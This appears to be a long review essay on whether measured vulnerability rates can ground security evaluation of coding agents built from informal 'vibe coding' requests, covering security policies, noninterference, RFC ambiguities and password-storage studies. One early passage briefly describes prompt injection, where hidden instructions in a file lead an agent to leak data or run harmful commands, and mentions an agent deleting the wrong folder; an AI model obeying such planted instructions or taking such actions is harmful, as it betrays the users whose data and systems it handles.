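# Can measured vulnerability rates ground a security evaluation of coding agents that work from informal requests?

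## Coding from informal requests, and what a security evaluation needs

A coding agent is a language model that plans software, edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns working code with little supervision. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. People often tell these agents what a program should do in a sentence or two of ordinary language, without saying who might misuse it. Researchers have often measured how frequently code written by language models is vulnerable. But calling code vulnerable means claiming that it allows something it should prevent, and in these cases the user never said what it should prevent. The question is whether the measured rates can still ground a security evaluation of coding agents, and if so, for which kinds of flaw.

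### From request to finished code

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop at the core of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The software around the model (the "harness") assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a note on file permissions and network access, any instruction files in the project, the current working directory and, finally, the user's message. The model then produces either a final reply or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. That message may be a question, but more often it is a report that the work is done, and the main output is the code now on the user's machine.

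Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. When told to fix failing tests, the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and edits the relevant files, and runs the tests again. Anthropic advises users to give the agent context and direction and let it work out the details.

The user might state security requirements, a project instruction file might contain them, or the agent might infer them from code already in the project. Otherwise, the model has only what it learned in training about how such programs usually look. This is usually the case when someone starts a new application from a single sentence. The verification step doesn't supply the missing requirements either, because a test that checks whether a colleague can download an invoice will still pass if a stranger can download it too.

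How much of this a person sees varies widely. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the tool completes lines and a developer approves each suggestion before it enters the file. At the fifth, labelled L4, the agent plans, writes, tests and submits its changes, and a human approves only the finished outcome.

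Their survey also covers dangers outside the present question, which concerns only the security of the delivered code. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a file that the agent reads while it works, which can induce the agent to leak data or run harmful commands. The danger there comes from the agent's own actions. But generated code can also be insecure without any attacker influencing how it is written because, according to Jha and colleagues, training rewards code that runs and satisfies the literal request, while security properties usually go unstated. Either problem can occur without the other. An agent may do no harm on the developer's machine yet deliver an application that exposes every customer's records to the internet, or it may write flawless code but delete the wrong folder while working.

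### Vibe coding

Building software this way became known as "vibe coding" in February 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted about a new kind of coding in which one can "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy described accepting every change without reading it, pasting in error messages without comment, and letting the code grow beyond what he could follow. He only mildly recommended this approach, and for throwaway weekend projects.

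Within weeks, people were using the term "vibe coding" more broadly than its author intended. By March, Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, was objecting that people applied it to any code written with AI help, and proposed keeping it for software whose builder does not review the code. His proposal did not take hold. Collins Dictionary made "vibe coding" its word of the year, and the BBC's *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins Dictionary* (2025) defines it as making an app or website by describing it to an AI, without mentioning review. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, suggested "agentic programming" for when a professional lets a model write all the code but still reads it and cares about its structure.

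Even that distinction has become hard to maintain. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admitted to no longer reviewing every line of production code. Willison's example was an endpoint that runs a database query and returns the results, which Claude Code reliably gets right. But deciding who may call the endpoint is a separate problem from getting the query right.

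Researchers have settled on a loose core definition of vibe coding. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*. Their minimum definition requires only that the developer express intent mainly in natural language and that a model write and revise the code. A stricter definition, closer to Karpathy's, adds that the developer reads little or none of the code and judges the program by how it behaves. The stricter definition is more relevant to security because a person who reads the code has a last chance to notice a missing protection. Here, "vibe coding" therefore means building software by describing it in ordinary language and accepting the agent's code with little or no review.

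Interviews in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) suggest that the problem is not confined to amateurs. Engineers who could name common vulnerabilities and describe good practice for access control still left security out of their first prompts and treated it as something to catch in review. The study calls this the "prompting gap". If these engineers then skip the review, nobody supplies the security requirement.

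### What a program must do, and what it must not allow

A functional specification states what a program must do for legitimate users and inputs. Short specifications are nearly always incomplete. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of the 2, while another could return 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurs more than once. Both programs satisfy the request as worded. A request is underspecified when several materially different programs or policies would satisfy it.

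A security policy states what a program must not allow, to whom, and against which attacker. Bishop (2003) defines a system as secure under a given policy if it can never enter a state that the policy forbids and users can never carry out a forbidden action. Bishop compares a university with an agency that breaks foreign codes. The university wants its papers on the open internet. The agency may not want it known that it is breaking ciphers, and would rather lose data than have an outsider read it. The same file server could therefore be secure for the university and insecure for the agency.

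Trying a program also reveals functional mistakes more readily than security mistakes. The user who wanted 1, 3, 4 sees the stray 2 on the first try and complains. According to *Testing for Software Security*, security bugs typically appear as additional behaviour in software that still does what it was supposed to do. The security researcher Wysopal similarly says that checking whether features work will never reveal that the code reading data from the network can overrun its memory. Vibe coding relies on this kind of checking, because the user tries the program and stops testing once it works.

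*Underspecified* can be given a precise sense for security. *Unsaid, Unsafe?* (2026), a study of code for hardware designs, takes a known type of weakness *w* and the set *O_w* of obligations that any design free of *w* must meet. A specification *s* is security-incomplete with respect to *w* when at least one obligation does not follow from what *s* states:

Incomplete(*s*, *w*) ⟺ there is an *o* in *O_w* such that content(*s*) ⊬ *o*

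A specification can cover an obligation by entailing it, without using the word "security". For example, it can state that a buffer must read as zero once an operation finishes. However, the definition takes the weakness and its obligations as given, so it identifies what a request omits relative to a list but does not help where two owners would want different lists.

Two public lists matter throughout this field. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. For example, CWE-787 is writing outside a memory buffer, and CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists specific vulnerabilities in specific products.

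The definition of a vulnerability is less settled than the CVE numbering system implies. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) joins two ideas with a semicolon: an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a set of conditions that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, uses only the policy wording in *Vulnerability*. It also lists three definitions from the US standards agency NIST, which are based on exploitable weaknesses and don't include policy.

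More than one CVE rule depends on the product's supplier. If a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, the bodies that assign CVE numbers should agree. A physical attack should not count as evidence of a vulnerability unless some feature, claim or policy defends the product against it. This works tolerably for products with documentation and a security team, but when an application is built from a one-sentence request, the supplier is the person who typed the request, who may have neither.

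An oracle is whatever is used in a test or study to determine whether a program's behaviour is acceptable, such as an expected output, an attack script or a human judge. An oracle can establish whether code meets a specification, but Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for whether the specification itself is right.

### The invoice request

Suppose the office manager of a small company tells a coding agent, "let my team upload invoices and share them by link". The agent builds a web application with an upload page, a list of files and a button that copies a link. The application works, but the request left several security decisions to the agent.

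An invoice link could be limited to signed-in members of the team or open to anyone who has it. People share invoices with customers and outside accountants, and making them log in would defeat the purpose. If anyone with the link may open it, the link has to be hard to guess. If an application numbers its invoices 1041, 1042, 1043 and puts the number in the link, a customer can read the next customer's invoice by changing one digit.

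The request also leaves open whether links expire. A permanent link suits the accountant who comes back at year's end, but it also works for anyone who is forwarded the email. The manager might want to let every team member delete uploads, or only the uploader, or nobody if the company has to keep its records.

The last decision is whether the application should unpack compressed archives, which the request doesn't specify. Suppliers sometimes send a month's invoices as one archive. When unpacked, a tiny malicious archive may expand until it fills the disk, or contain file names crafted to overwrite files elsewhere on the server. The agent could have the application refuse archives, unpack them within strict limits, or store them unopened. Storing them unopened protects the server but leaves the danger to the colleague who downloads one.

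This applies beyond invoices. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) uses the request "implement a file upload service", which does not specify whether the service will be open to the public, an internal network or a few trusted users.

Suppose the agent chose long random links that anyone can open. The code is secure in this respect if the manager meant "anyone I send it to", but not if the manager meant "my team". Both policies fit the request, so the verdict is undetermined, and examining the code further will not change that. An archive that overwrites the server's files seems different, because it is hard to imagine a manager who wanted that.

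### What would ground an evaluation

Jha and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 vibe-coded applications. Figures like that can ground an evaluation of coding agents only if there is a target to check the code against, the check is reliable, the tasks resemble real use, and the result carries over to other requests.

The target is a statement of what the code must not allow, definite enough that two people could apply it and agree. Standard practice is to write it first. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) notes that under NIST's guidance, organisations define security requirements and then design software to meet them, whereas benchmarks for secure code give the agent a functional task without such requirements. These benchmarks still grade the result, so someone other than the user has written a target. Researchers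 can also recover a target afterwards. The method in *Security Is Relative* (2026) compares vulnerable code with its repaired version and writes down the implicit requirement that the repair meets and the original breaks. This works only if someone has already decided what was wrong and repaired it, which nobody has done for the invoice application.

A clear target is of little use without a way to check whether the code meets it. Static analysers, which look for weaknesses in code without running it, are good at spotting dangerous function calls but poor at noticing when a permission check is missing. Hidden security tests, which run attacks the agent has not seen against the finished program, demonstrate real failures, but passing them shows only that the program withstood the attacks the test writer thought of.

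The tasks in a security evaluation matter because filling in one function from a careful description is a different job from building an invoice application. Real use involves short requests, whole applications, tools, and often several rounds of correction from the user.

Finally, the result has to apply to requests outside the study. A vulnerability rate is an average over a set of tasks, so it depends on how often the chosen tasks involve access control, file handling or cryptography. An agent's score on a hundred of these tasks is informative about the office manager's invoice request only if that request resembles them in both its programming and the protections it needs. This condition can fail even when the other three hold. A study may accurately measure how often agents enforce one policy without showing what they would do for an owner who wanted a different one.

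### Three positions

One answer is that known weaknesses already provide a sufficient target. MITRE says the purpose of CWE is to help people who know the weaknesses eliminate them before deployment, and that does not seem to depend on what a particular user wants. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) has a category of "hidden security rules", requirements that safe code must meet even when the request omits them, such as hashing passwords before storing them and checking permissions on the server. On this view, the archive flaw still counts as a flaw even though the manager said nothing about archives. The links are harder for this view to handle, because a catalogue can include missing authorisation as a type of weakness, but an evaluator has to know who was authorised to find an instance of it.

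The opposite answer is that without a stated policy, a security evaluation has no target. This follows naturally from Bishop's definition. In the discussion printed in *The Dark Side of the Code*, Bruce Christianson credits Edsger Dijkstra, with some hesitation, with the remark that a system nobody has formally specified "can never be insecure, it can only be surprising". If that is right, a benchmark that fails the invoice application has measured how far the application departs from the benchmark author's policy, and the manager may disregard the result. The CVE and CERT/CC definitions do allow implicit policies, but someone then has to determine what the implicit policy was, and the manager, the security profession and the benchmark's author may each give a different answer.

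The remaining position is that the answer depends on the security property. Almost any owner would reject some flaws, professional custom determines whether some other protections are required, and certain choices belong to the owner alone. A single study's finding that uploaded archives overwrite server files could then be well grounded while its finding that outsiders can open links is not, even if it used the same agent, the same task and equally careful tests for both. An overall vulnerability rate would add the two together. Unlike the other two positions, this one needs a way to sort security properties that does not simply follow the intuitions of whoever runs the study.

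## Theory: can code be insecure without a stated policy?

The same invoice application, with its long random links, can be secure for one manager and insecure for another. Security is therefore a relation between code and a policy, not a property of code alone.

The policy has to include an attacker. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) lists what the builder of secure software needs to know: what attackers can access (from a cash machine's keyboard to the program's object code), who they are and what resources they have (from a bored graduate student to an intelligence agency), and how much needs protecting. Random links keep out a stranger who guesses addresses, but not a former employee who kept the emails containing them. Attackers can also make rare flaws matter. A spreadsheet user can tolerate a fault that appears once in a million runs, but an attacker who learns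 of it can trigger it every time.

Debugging works in a similar way. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) separates causes from errors. A programmer can prove a cause by changing the code, running it again and seeing whether the failure goes away. No experiment can prove an error, because an error is a deviation from what is right. Without a formal specification, Zeller writes, "there are no errors, only surprises", and the programmer has to decide whether a surprise is welcome. Christianson credits a similar remark to Dijkstra. In the invoice application, an experiment could prove that an outsider got in because the code has no login check, but it couldn't prove that the code should have had one.

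Krsul (1998), in *Software Vulnerability Analysis*, reviewed the definitions of "vulnerability" then in use and found that all of them depended on a policy. Bishop and Bailey's definition, for example, relies on dividing states into authorised and unauthorised, much like Bishop's definition of a secure system. Krsul objected on practical grounds that every program would need its own division, based on what that program is for.

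### A system with only secure states

A stated policy can still be the wrong one. In the 1980s, the US government's criteria for computers that handle classified data relied on a model by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula. Roughly, a state was secure if nobody could read documents above their clearance or copy secrets into less classified files. A system was secure if it started in a secure state and moved only to other secure states.

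John McLean answered with an imaginary computer called System Z. *The Foundations of Computer Security* (Good, 1986) describes how it downgrades everything so that anyone can open anything. Nothing is then above anyone's clearance, so nobody can read above their clearance, and every state meets the definition of security. Some of McLean's colleagues called the example stupid and bizarre. Good replied that the fault was in the definition that System Z satisfied.

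The example is a strong argument for writing policies carefully, but it is also evidence that a system can be insecure without violating a stated policy. System Z struck Good as "obviously" insecure, although it broke no rule of the definition then in force. He must have been relying on a requirement the definition left out, presumably that a computer shouldn't relabel secrets just because someone asks for them. But an archive that was declassifying its whole collection might want something very like System Z. Good himself thought that a record of everything that leaves the machine might be enough security for some systems, since people who expect to get caught tend to behave.

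### What a proof of security proves

Even a mathematical proof doesn't show that code is secure without qualification. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) distinguishes three meanings of "secure": the system withstands the attacks that people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks feasible for an attacker with specified powers. Proofs support the third claim, but non-experts tend to think they support the second. In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, alongside words such as "unhackable" and "bug free".

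One of their examples is a set of proofs that programs on an ARM processor cannot leak information to each other. The model covers the processor's registers and memory but has no clock, so the theorem holds only for attackers who cannot measure time, and real attackers can. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, describes a similar case with seL4, whose developers had proved that it kept secrets according to a given policy. The Spectre attack then recovered secrets from small differences in execution time. The theorem was still true, but it didn't cover attackers who could measure those differences.

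A proof is still valuable. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, described the benefit as taking 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", which leaves the assumptions to check for problems. But for the invoice application, the policy was already the doubtful part. *tl;dr (2024)*, an essay on AI and software engineering, points out that verification cannot show that a specification captures what the client wanted. The office manager could not easily check this either. According to Murray and van Oorschot, Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand what seL4's main theorem claimed.

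### Properties of one run and of many

Some security requirements concern single runs of a program. A *safety property* is a requirement that a particular bad thing never happens, and any run that breaks it does so at an identifiable moment. For example, an application might be required never to write a file outside the upload folder. A monitor could enforce this by stopping a run just before the forbidden write.

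Secrecy often needs something else. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined *noninterference*: one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can observe. For a program with a secret input *h*, a public input *l* and a public output, this amounts to

Out(*l*, *h₁*) = Out(*l*, *h₂*) for all *l*, *h₁* and *h₂*.

If the invoice application returns "access denied" when a stranger requests an invoice that exists and "not found" when it doesn't, a competitor can find out which invoice numbers are in use. Each response looks fine by itself. The leak is in the difference between them, so nobody could discover it by inspecting a single run.

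Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later put such requirements into a general theory. Let *T* be the set of all runs a program can produce. An ordinary property is a set *P* of acceptable runs, and the program has the property if *T* ⊆ *P*. A *hyperproperty* is a set *H* of acceptable sets of runs, and the program has it if *T* ∈ *H*. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, so a test that launches one attack and checks the result will miss many leaks, though it can catch a file in the wrong folder.

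### Correct programs that leak

The distinction matters for informal requests because a programmer can fill in a loose specification correctly and still leak a secret. *Programming Without Refining (2018)* uses the standard definition, on which a program is correct if it "refines" its specification. In the simplest case, this means that for each input it gives one of the outputs the specification allows. The paper's example takes a natural number *s* and allows any result from *s²* to *s³*, so for the input 2, any result from 4 to 8 is correct. Suppose the machine also holds a secret bit, and for this input the program returns 4 when the bit is 0 and 5 when it is 1. Both results are correct, but they reveal the bit to anyone who sees them.

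The smallest example of the problem is the specification "output any bit". It allows the runs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), where each pair lists the secret and then the output. The specification leaks nothing, since either output is possible whatever the secret is. But a deterministic program must give one fixed output for each secret, so there are only four such programs. They always output 0, always output 1, output the secret, or output its opposite. All four are correct, but the last two reveal the secret completely.

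Refinement can't break a safety property, because it only removes runs, and if all the runs in *T* are acceptable, so are the ones that remain. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of runs, so a subset may violate it even if the full set satisfies it. Refinement does preserve a stricter form of noninterference, which requires any two runs with the same public input to have the same public output, but "output any bit" doesn't satisfy that form.

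A request to share invoices by link is a loose specification of this kind. The link needs an identifier, and any unused string would work. An agent could number the invoices in order, which would let customers estimate how many the company sends. It could also build the identifier from the customer's name and the amount owed, which would reveal both to anyone who sees the link. Either identifier would satisfy the manager's request.

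Processor designers have a partial remedy. Murray and van Oorschot report that ARM's manual leaves certain results "UNKNOWN" so that manufacturers can do what is convenient, but an UNKNOWN value must not return information unavailable at the current or a lower level of privilege. ARM can write such a rule because its processors have ranked privilege levels. In the invoice application, somebody would first have to decide what the outside accountant may know that a customer may not.

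### Observing insecurity

Even with a settled policy, observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, as Cormac Herley argued in 2016. So nobody can refute the claim that a particular protection is necessary. A system without it might survive for ten years only because the right attacker hasn't come along. Security advice therefore tends to accumulate, since new attacks can justify adding countermeasures but no observation can show that an existing one is unnecessary.

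Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, mostly agrees, but adds that people can still compare what protections cost with what they achieve, even if this is "more of an art than a science". Böhme responds by treating a guarantee as provisional. He proposes repeatedly looking for an attack that defeats it, then repairing both the program and the method that missed the attack, which improves the guarantee but never makes it final. Murray and van Oorschot point out that the assurance from testing is conditional too. Testing a program with random inputs gives assurance only if the program, once in use, never reaches a state that the tests missed.

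The easy half of Herley's asymmetry assumes a policy. If a researcher sees a stranger open an invoice, that is a breach only if strangers weren't supposed to open invoices. Böhme reasonably defines confidentiality as attackers being unable to read what they should not read, but the owner has to decide what they should not read. Until the owner decides, a successful attack script shows what the program allows, but not whether that is a flaw.

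### Verdicts when several policies fit

The undetermined verdict can now have a more exact definition. Let *r* be a request and Π(*r*) the set of policies compatible with it, each with its attacker. Code written for *r* is

- insecure if it violates every policy in Π(*r*),
- secure if it satisfies every policy in Π(*r*),
- undetermined if it satisfies some and violates others.

*Correctness and completeness of logic programs (2014)* provides a precedent outside security. It considers a sorting program with a step that inserts an item into a list. The paper finds that an exact specification of this step is hard to give and would be counterproductive early in development. Some results can reasonably be called either correct or wrong, and the choice leads to different repaired programs. The paper therefore uses two specifications, one for the answers a program must give and a wider one for the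 answers it may give. Answers allowed only by the wider specification are neither required nor wrong.

A small company might have either of two policies on who can open an invoice, and an agent might choose any of three designs.

| Design | Policy A: only signed-in team members may open invoices | Policy B: only team members and people who were sent the link may open an invoice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
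| Numbered links, no login | violates | violates | insecure |
| Long random links, no login | violates | satisfies | undetermined |
| Team login required | satisfies | satisfies | secure |

In the last row, requiring a login satisfies policy B, because a program can't violate a policy that only forbids things by forbidding more. But the accountant can't open the invoice, so the application doesn't work as intended under policy B. An agent could get a perfect security verdict on every request by delivering programs that do nothing. Böhme notes that many defences require deciding both what an attacker must never be able to do and what a user must always be able to do. For the same reason, a security verdict for an informal request needs a functional verdict alongside it.

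The result in the first row depends on which policies Π(*r*) contains. A town council that publishes all its spending could make the same request and wouldn't care if people found other invoices by changing a digit. Adding its policy to the set changes the result from "insecure" to "undetermined". If the set also includes a policy that permits everything, no code is ever insecure. The dispute over whether a security evaluation has a target is largely about how big this set is. Someone who thinks the catalogue of known weaknesses is sufficient in effect admits a single policy, while someone who thinks unspecified code can only be surprising admits every policy that the request's wording doesn't rule out.

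Judging whole programs can also mislead. Suppose one owner wants to keep outsiders from opening files but doesn't mind who deletes them, while another lets outsiders open files but wants only the uploader to delete them. An application that lets anyone open a file and any team member delete it violates both policies, so it counts as insecure, even though no single behavior violates both. It is safer to judge each decision separately.

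### Filling the silence

The case for admitting fewer policies is strong, starting with flaws that give an attacker control of the program. An attacker who can write outside a memory buffer can often make the program run instructions of the attacker's choosing, and can then do anything the program could do. The flaw therefore violates every policy that forbids at least one of those things, and an evaluator doesn't need to know which one. The same is true of a flaw that lets an uploaded archive overwrite the application's own code. Böhme counts undefined behaviour, and memory errors in particular, as the largest class of security flaws today.

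Specifications can be wrong, too. In one of Krsul's examples, the requirements call for an eight-character password field that accepts only capital letters, because somebody assumed that no computer could try all the combinations. Krsul counts the system as vulnerable even though it follows its requirements exactly. There are about 209 billion combinations, and a machine that tests a billion a second gets through them in under four minutes. If a program can meet its stated specification and still be insecure, the specification isn't the only standard. Krsul also writes of "expected policies". People who run a web browser clearly expect and want it to leave their other files alone, even though they never wrote this down and the operating systems Krsul was discussing would have let it read them all.

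Someone who orders a house doesn't have to ask for safe wiring, because the building code requires it. *tl;dr* observes that ordinary handy people can follow these codes as well as architects can, and *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen (2021)*, a study of how programmers store passwords, credits Haigh and Landwehr with proposing security specifications on the same model. Some legal requirements also apply to software whether or not the request mentions them. The EU's data protection regulation requires that, by default, personal data not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. Numbered links to invoices that name private customers are hard to reconcile with that requirement.

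For web applications, the nearest thing to a building code is the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Version 5.0, from 2025, contains about 350 requirements at three levels of strictness. It covers both archive problems by requiring the application to check an archive's unpacked size and number of files before opening it, and to ignore any folder names the archive supplies. Two evaluators who adopt ASVS as the default policy could apply these rules and reach the same verdict.

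ASVS still leaves some policy decisions to its users. For access control, it requires documentation that defines who may use which functions and data, and it requires the application to enforce those rules, but it can't supply the rules themselves. Someone also has to choose an ASVS level, which means deciding how much protection the data deserve.

When an office manager who has never heard of OWASP asks for code without mentioning security, it seems more reasonable to read the silence as leaving the ordinary precautions to whoever knows them, as people do with electricians, than as giving them up. The National Research Council describes a specification as an agreement in which the client promises not to rely on anything it doesn't guarantee. That rule is sensible between engineers, but the manager made no such promise and wouldn't know which protections it gave up. Herley's argument is a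 reason not to trust custom too far, because a default list is easier to lengthen than to shorten. For years, professional practice was to make people change their passwords every few months, which NIST's guidelines have advised against since 2017.

### Three classes of requirement

These arguments work for only some requirements, so it makes sense to sort requirements by how far plausible owners would agree on them. The division below is a proposal and does not come from any standard or from the works above.

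A *general defect* is a flaw that almost any owner would reject, whatever the request, such as writing outside a memory buffer. A *customary requirement* is a protection that professional practice expects of this type of software even when the request doesn't mention it. An owner might reasonably do without it, but would have to say so. An *owner's policy* is a choice on which plausible owners differ and which custom doesn't settle, such as who may read a given record. A general defect violates practically every policy that anyone would include in Π(*r*). Breaking a customary requirement violates every policy that remains after removing those with unstated departures from normal practice. On a matter of owner's policy, even the remaining policies differ, so the verdict is undetermined.

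An evaluator can classify a flaw by asking whether an informed owner could want the behaviour. If hardly any owners could, the flaw is a general defect. If some could, the evaluator then needs to find out whether practitioners would add the protection without asking the owner.

Whether an application should run text typed by a user as a database command depends on its purpose. A database administrator's console exists to do this, but no owner wants it to happen in an invoice search box. SQL injection is a general defect in the invoice application only because it is clear from the request that the people searching for invoices are not supposed to be running the database.

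Hashing passwords belongs with the customary requirements, although it seems almost as universal, since a site that stores passwords in plain text exposes every user once somebody steals the file. Hashing matters only after some other defence has failed, so its value depends on the attacker the owner has in mind. Also, a password manager can't hash the passwords it keeps, because it has to give them back, so the usual practice is to encrypt them.

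Some features fall into more than one class. If anyone with a link can open an invoice, custom requires the link to be hard to guess, but the owner decides whether having the link should be enough. Custom also requires a limit on how far an archive may expand, but the right limit for a firm that receives scanned blueprints would be far too high for one that receives one-page bills. A test with a fixed limit would check both whether the code follows the custom and whether it matches the test author's guess at the right limit.

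The hardest cases are flaws that nobody recognised beforehand. Böhme describes an image tool that Google shipped with Android in 2018. Users cropped pictures before sharing them, for example to cut out a credit card number, but the file kept the part they had removed. Researchers did not notice until 2023. Few owners would defend the behaviour now, but whether it is a defect depends on how the file is used. Keeping the cropped part lets the user undo the crop, which is useful as long as the file stays on the user's own machine. It was a flaw in this tool because people sent the pictures to others.

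The class depends on the program and the attacker as well as on the fault, so an evaluator cannot assign a fixed class to each CWE number. For example, CWE-862, missing authorisation, covers both an application that lets any visitor delete every invoice, which hardly any company would accept, and one that lets a colleague delete an upload, which many would.

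## Studies of human developers working from silent or ambiguous requirements

Whether a protection is customary depends partly on what practitioners do when nobody mentions it. Researchers have studied this using internet standards, which still have gaps after lengthy expert review, and short programming tasks whose instructions don't mention security.

### Three readings of one standard

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which internet addresses they can reach. The protocol does not verify these announcements, so one network can claim another's addresses and receive its traffic. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) counters this with signed records of which network may announce which addresses. Programs called validators download the records, check them and pass the results to routers. The rules fill about 50 standards documents, called RFCs.

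In *The Fault in Our Drafts*, Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) compared the three most popular RPKI validators, Routinator, rpki-client and Fort. They generated about 20 million altered records, ran all three programs on them and looked for differences in the results and error logs. After merging duplicates, they had 61 previously undocumented discrepancies. They traced 23 to defects in the RFCs and the other 38 to validators not following clear requirements.

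This test didn't need a list of right answers because RPKI is supposed to give every network the same result for the same record. Any disagreement between validators is therefore a failure, whichever one is right. Few applications require the same result everywhere, since their owners can want different policies.

The researchers traced discrepancies back to the standards. They collected every passage relevant to the behaviour, examined whether the wording could have led to it, and wrote test records to see how each validator handled the point. They counted a requirement as vague only if two conflicting programs could both comply with it. They also looked for cases the text didn't cover, requirements that contradicted each other, and related rules scattered across documents without proper references.

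One RFC, for example, forbids extra "fields" in a certificate without defining the term. Fort's developers took the ban to cover an organisation's name, so Fort treated more than 6,000 blocks of Amazon's addresses as unprotected. Routinator accepts certificates that include the name, and the text supports either reading.

Comparing programs reveals a gap in a specification only if developers fill it differently. The RFCs suggest limiting the length of a chain of record servers but give no number, and they set no limit on how many servers can branch off from one. The three validators cap the length at 11, 30 and 31, but none caps the branching, so an attacker who creates enough branches can stall them all. Jacobsen and colleagues knew about the branching problem from earlier research.

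Some errors also leave the visible response unchanged. *ProtocolGuard*, by Song, Pei and colleagues, describes a message server that must accept client names of up to 23 bytes and may accept longer ones. The server silently cuts off the end of longer names and sends the same success message a correct server would. Two clients can then end up with the same name, which lets one impersonate the other. The server obeys the written rule about length but breaks an unwritten rule that names must stay distinct.

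The RPKI study is good evidence that the standards permitted 23 of the discrepancies, but weaker evidence that better wording would have prevented them, since nobody gave rewritten RFCs to new developers. The other 38 discrepancies occurred even though the wording was clear, which is a reason to doubt that better wording would have been enough. Many of those 38 involved checks that the researchers considered currently unimportant for security, and developers may have skipped them for that reason.

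In one case, developers followed professional custom instead of the written requirement. An RFC specifies that validators continue downloading even if a server's HTTPS certificate is invalid, because the records carry their own signatures. None of the three validators does this, and an older one that did was given a CVE entry for it (CVE-2020-16163). Since there was a reason for the exception, following custom can lead to a policy that is wrong for a particular program.

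### Silence as design freedom

In *A Case for Exploit-Robust and Attack-Aware Protocol RFCs* (2006), Pothamsetty and Mateti argued that implementers mostly follow RFCs faithfully but take any silence as "design freedom". For example, the RFC for one protocol that sets up encrypted connections defines a field for the length of a message but doesn't give a minimum or maximum. The OpenBSD implementation didn't check the length it received, which made it vulnerable. Similarly, the RFC for TCP explains how to answer legitimate packets but not packets with impossible combinations of flags. Operating systems answer these differently, and attackers use the differences to identify the system.

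Pothamsetty and Mateti believed that explicit limits would have prevented many such flaws. They chose their examples because something had gone wrong, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often silent requirements lead to flaws. Developers can also ignore a limit that the standard states, as happened with the RPKI validators.

They advised implementers to treat any packet that the RFC doesn't describe as invalid and drop it. An agent that applied this rule to the invoice request would refuse archives, since the manager mentioned only invoices. The rule is less helpful for the links, because the manager asked for sharing but didn't say with whom.

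They also thought it more practical to improve the standards than to train programmers, because far fewer people write standards than implement them. With coding agents, huge numbers of people write the requests but only a few companies build the leading models, so the same reasoning supports putting the security knowledge into the agent.

In *RFCScope*, Pawagi, Shao and colleagues classified 273 verified technical corrections to internet standards (RFCs) published between January 2014 and January 2025. They found that 202 concerned inconsistencies, such as two documents giving different limits for the same value, and 37 concerned missing information. The remaining 34 were mostly editorial or administrative. In 15 of the 37 omissions, the answer wasn't in the RFC or any document it cited, and settling it took implementers' experience and discussion with the RFC's authors. One RFC on pausing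 media streams, for instance, requires the sender to report the number of the last packet sent before the pause, but doesn't cover streams that pause before sending anything.

These figures probably understate how common omissions are. People report only the errors they notice, and they can see a contradiction in the text but may not notice an omission until a program encounters the missing case. Informal requests, by contrast, probably contain more omissions than contradictions, because a single sentence has little room to contradict itself and leaves most details unspecified.

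### Storing passwords without instructions

Password storage is a good test of what developers do when a task doesn't mention a protection that their profession expects. A website should store only a *hash* of each password, a value computed from the password that is hard to reverse. It should also mix in a random *salt*, so that identical passwords get different hashes, and use a deliberately slow hash function, so that guessing passwords takes longer.

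Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students up to a day to write the registration code for a university social network. They told half the students to store passwords securely and the other half that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. None of the ten students in the second group hashed the passwords. Seven of the ten who were told to store them securely did, and four of them met the researchers' standard for industry best practice.

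Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference. In interviews afterwards, nine of the ten students without instructions showed at least a basic understanding of hashing. Eight said that the task hadn't required secure storage or that they hadn't realised it was a requirement. Some students guessed at the owner's policy from the setting, saying they would have done more for a security company or if the data had been medical.

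Many students also said they would have written secure code for a real employer. After extending the student experiment to 40 people in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested this claim in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019). They posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site. They left one freelancer out of the statistics because he suspected a study. *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the freelancer experiment with people who knew it was research.

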